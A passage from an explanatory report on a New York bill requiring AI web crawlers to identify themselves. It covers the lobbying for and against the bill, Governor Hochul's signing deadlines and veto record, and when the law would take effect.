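The memo could matter in court because New York judges sometimes consult such memos when a statute is unclear, and the bill doesn't define "economic harm". An attorney general who wanted to count lost readers as harm could cite the memo, where the sponsor complained about them.

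### The publishers' part in writing it

When Gianaris introduced the bill, the News/Media Alliance announced that it had been "closely engaged with legislators" in drafting it. After the Senate vote, the Alliance claimed a larger role, saying that it and the New York News Publishers Association had led the effort to draft and promote the legislation. Trade groups often help write bills. The Alliance did not specify in either statement which parts of this one came from publishers.

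Danielle Coffey, who heads the Alliance, argued in April that publishers had tried to stop the bots themselves and that market forces weren't solving the problem. In its announcement, the Alliance described Google and OpenAI as legitimate companies that identify their crawlers. It blamed "unscrupulous companies" that hide their identity and often their country of origin.

This was a shrewd way to present the bill, since lawmakers could vote for it without seeming to attack the best-known technology companies. But under the bill's text, Google and OpenAI would have the same duties as everyone else.

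Broadcasters seem to have joined the campaign later. The bill's April version didn't mention radio or television, and the Alliance's statement on the Senate vote credited only the two publishers' groups with leading the work. After the Assembly vote, David Donovan of the New York State Broadcasters Association celebrated with them in a joint announcement. Bloomberg Government reports that Donovan's group and the New York News Publishers Association both lobbied for the bill. The broadcasters may well have asked for the May amendment that extended the bill to them, though their public statements don't mention it.

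The publishers didn't get everything in the original bill, because the same amendment replaced their right to sue with enforcement by the attorney general.

### Opposition before and after the vote

The technology industry's first known objection was a letter from NetChoice on 4 June, seven weeks after the bill's introduction. The Senate had already passed the bill, and the Assembly passed it on 5 June. NetChoice asked the Assembly's speaker, Carl Heastie, and its minority leader, Edward Ra, to stop the bill for the year and bring the interested parties together to write a better one before the next session. Other opponents may have lobbied privately. On 8 June, Bloomberg Government reported that technology and business groups had not yet disclosed a position on the bill in state filings.

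Besides objecting to the wording, NetChoice warned that the bill would drive investment and jobs out of New York and hurt start-ups most, but it gave no estimate. The argument is flawed because the bill has no geographical limit, so a start-up that moved from Brooklyn to New Jersey would have the same duties as before.

Civil liberties groups made their joint appeal two months after the vote, when only the governor could stop the bill. On 3 August, EFF announced a joint letter asking for a veto, and the Internet Archive explained the next day why it had signed. The letter had either 18 or 19 signatories. The headline of the announcement, Alajaji and Noble's *EFF Joins 18 Civil Rights Organizations Calling on Governor Hochul* (2026), suggests 18 groups plus EFF, but the text says EFF joined "a group of 18", which may or may not include EFF.

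The Archive's position is awkward for the publishers. In April the Alliance had named libraries among the websites that bad bots were straining, and the Archive is one of the best-known online libraries. The Archive agreed that bots were a strain but still wanted a veto because it feared the bill would harm its own crawlers.

The opponents want different things from the governor. NetChoice said it would work with the legislature on another version, so changes to the bill might satisfy some of its members, though its letter notes that it doesn't necessarily represent every member's views. EFF wants "narrow technical solutions" to excessive crawling and objects to forcing crawlers to identify themselves at all. It could remain opposed even if Hochul agreed to a shorter list of uses or a stricter subpoena process.

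### How a New York governor decides

New York's constitution gives the governor ten days, excluding Sundays, to act on a bill. The period starts when the legislature delivers the bill to her, not when it passes. The bill becomes law if she signs it or does nothing within that time. If she vetoes it, she returns it with her objections, and the legislature can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house.

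Once the legislature has finally adjourned for the year, the governor has 30 days to act instead of ten, and a bill she ignores dies, which is called a pocket veto. New York's legislative leaders usually avoid a final adjournment in June so that they can call members back, so the ten-day rule normally applies during the autumn.

In practice the governor has much more than ten days, because the legislature holds back most bills until her office asks for them. Hughes (2026) reports in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* that lawmakers passed more than 750 bills this session and that Hochul described a long process for prioritising them. If the legislature had delivered them all in June, she would have had to decide on hundreds within two weeks. The delay also gives lobbyists another six months to try to persuade her staff.

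The bills Hochul finished in November show how the ten-day deadline works. Clark (2026) writes in *Full list* that Hochul had called up 61 bills "the week before last" and signed the final two on Monday 23 November. A bill delivered on Wednesday 11 November would have been due that Monday, because the ten days exclude the two Sundays in between.

Governors usually finish the year's bills by 31 December, the deadline given in the Assembly member's newsletter, but the 30-day rule can allow a decision in January on a bill delivered late in the year. In January 2023, for example, Hochul vetoed a bill on wrongful-death lawsuits seven months after the legislature passed it.

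Hochul can't strike individual clauses from a bill like this one, but she can negotiate changes before signing it. She signs the original text, and lawmakers promise to pass a second bill in the new year that makes the agreed changes. New Yorkers call the second bill a chapter amendment, because each signed bill becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws. The changes can be substantial. In December 2025, Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Bores's law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, with agreed changes that included cutting the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

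A chapter amendment depends on trust, because the governor signs the bill before the legislature has voted on the agreed changes. Lawmakers normally keep their promise to pass them, partly because they will need her signature again. If Hochul and the sponsors agreed to narrow the list of uses in the crawler bill, the original, broader list would be law until the legislature passed the change.

### Has Hochul decided?

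In June a spokesperson told reporters that Hochul was reviewing the bill and had not taken a position, according to Government Technology. The latest published statement of its status is from 13 October, when Martinez and colleagues, lawyers at ZwillGen, described it as still awaiting her signature.

The legislature cannot have formally delivered the bill to Hochul as early as some accounts suggest. PPC Land's timeline dates the delivery to 5 June, and the Internet Archive wrote in August that the bill was on her desk. If the legislature had delivered it on 5 June, the 10-day period, which excludes Sundays, would have ended on 17 June, and even the 30-day period would have ended on 5 July. The bill would then have become law or died long before October. Both accounts probably mean only that the bill had passed and was awaiting her decision.

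The crawler bill is a little harder to rule out of the November batch, in which Hochul signed 40 bills and vetoed 21. Clark identifies bills by their sponsors in both houses, and the newsletter's list of people mentioned includes Gianaris but not Otis. Clark therefore probably didn't discuss the crawler bill, but it could still be one of the dozens of other bills in the batch.

The publishers' silence is better evidence that Hochul hasn't signed the bill. The Alliance put out statements when Gianaris introduced it, when the Senate passed it and when the Assembly passed it, so it would probably have announced a signature too. EFF would have had as much reason to announce a veto. Most likely, the bill either hasn't been delivered to Hochul or is awaiting her decision.

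### Her record on similar bills

Hochul has signed some restrictions on AI this autumn, including a bill in late October that bars AI chatbots from certain interactions with minors, such as posing as their friends or romantic partners, according to News 12's *Hochul signs bills to fight baby monitor hacking, AI chatbot dangers* (2026).

In November the governor vetoed the AI accuracy-warning bill. Its sponsors, Assembly member Clyde Vanel and Senator Kristen Gonzalez, introduced it after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including them. The legislature had passed that bill almost unanimously, Campbell reports, so the 60–1 vote for the crawler bill offers little protection against a veto.

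Hochul raised free-speech concerns and also wrote that, while she supports "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI", this bill took an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" to every generative system. The crawler bill could draw the same complaint about inflexibility because it makes no exception for archives or reporters.

The accuracy-warning bill drew similar lobbying. NetChoice opposed it and raised constitutional objections, and Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied the governor on it, according to state disclosure records cited by Campbell. It is hard to know how much this influenced her. The crawler bill has organised supporters in the news business and opponents in technology, so she would disappoint a well-connected industry whether she signed or vetoed it.

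The governor disappointed the news industry in December 2025 by vetoing a bill to preserve journalists' access to police radio, which some departments had begun to encrypt. She thought local governments should decide the matter. Government Technology reports that lawmakers passed a similar bill in June 2026, in the same week as the crawler bill.

The governor doesn't always sign a bill on the second attempt. In November she again vetoed a bill to stop homeowners' associations from banning pollinator-friendly gardens. Clark quotes her repeating her earlier objection that it would interfere with private agreements between property owners. She also vetoed a bill to stop utilities from passing certain legal and insurance costs on to customers, reasoning that companies can't fully control those costs. Her concern there about burdens on business resembles NetChoice's argument about crawlers, though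 utilities and AI companies differ in most other ways.

In 2025 Hochul vetoed or negotiated amendments to 228 bills, about 27% of the total. Her veto rate was lower, because that figure includes bills she signed after winning changes. It also covers many local and routine bills that nobody opposed. In the November batch she vetoed about a third of the bills and negotiated chapter amendments to at least five of the 40 she signed. But Clark describes that batch, which included her first vetoes of 2026, as Hochul's first of the year with several controversial items. A bill with active opponents probably faces worse odds than the yearly average, though neither set of numbers is enough to estimate how much worse.

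If the governor vetoed the crawler bill, the legislature could override her with the votes of 42 of the 63 senators and 100 of the 150 Assembly members. The bill had 60 votes in the Senate in June. But New York legislatures rarely override vetoes, and the current two-year term ends on 31 December. After that, the sponsors would have to introduce a new bill.

### When the law would take effect

The act would take effect 90 days after it becomes law, according to the New York State Senate text. PPC Land estimated in June that this would be early September at the earliest, assuming Hochul signed the bill almost at once.

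Suppose the legislature delivers the bill on Monday 7 December 2026. If the ten-day rule applies, Hochul has until Friday 18 December, because the count leaves out Sunday the 13th. Companies would have to comply from 18 March 2027 if she signed on the 18th, or from 31 March if she signed on 31 December.

A chapter amendment could postpone that date as well as change the duties, but lawmakers would have little time. The new session opens on 6 January 2027. If Hochul signed the bill on 18 December, the original version would take effect ten weeks later. The legislature would have to pass the agreed changes, and Hochul would have to sign them, before then.
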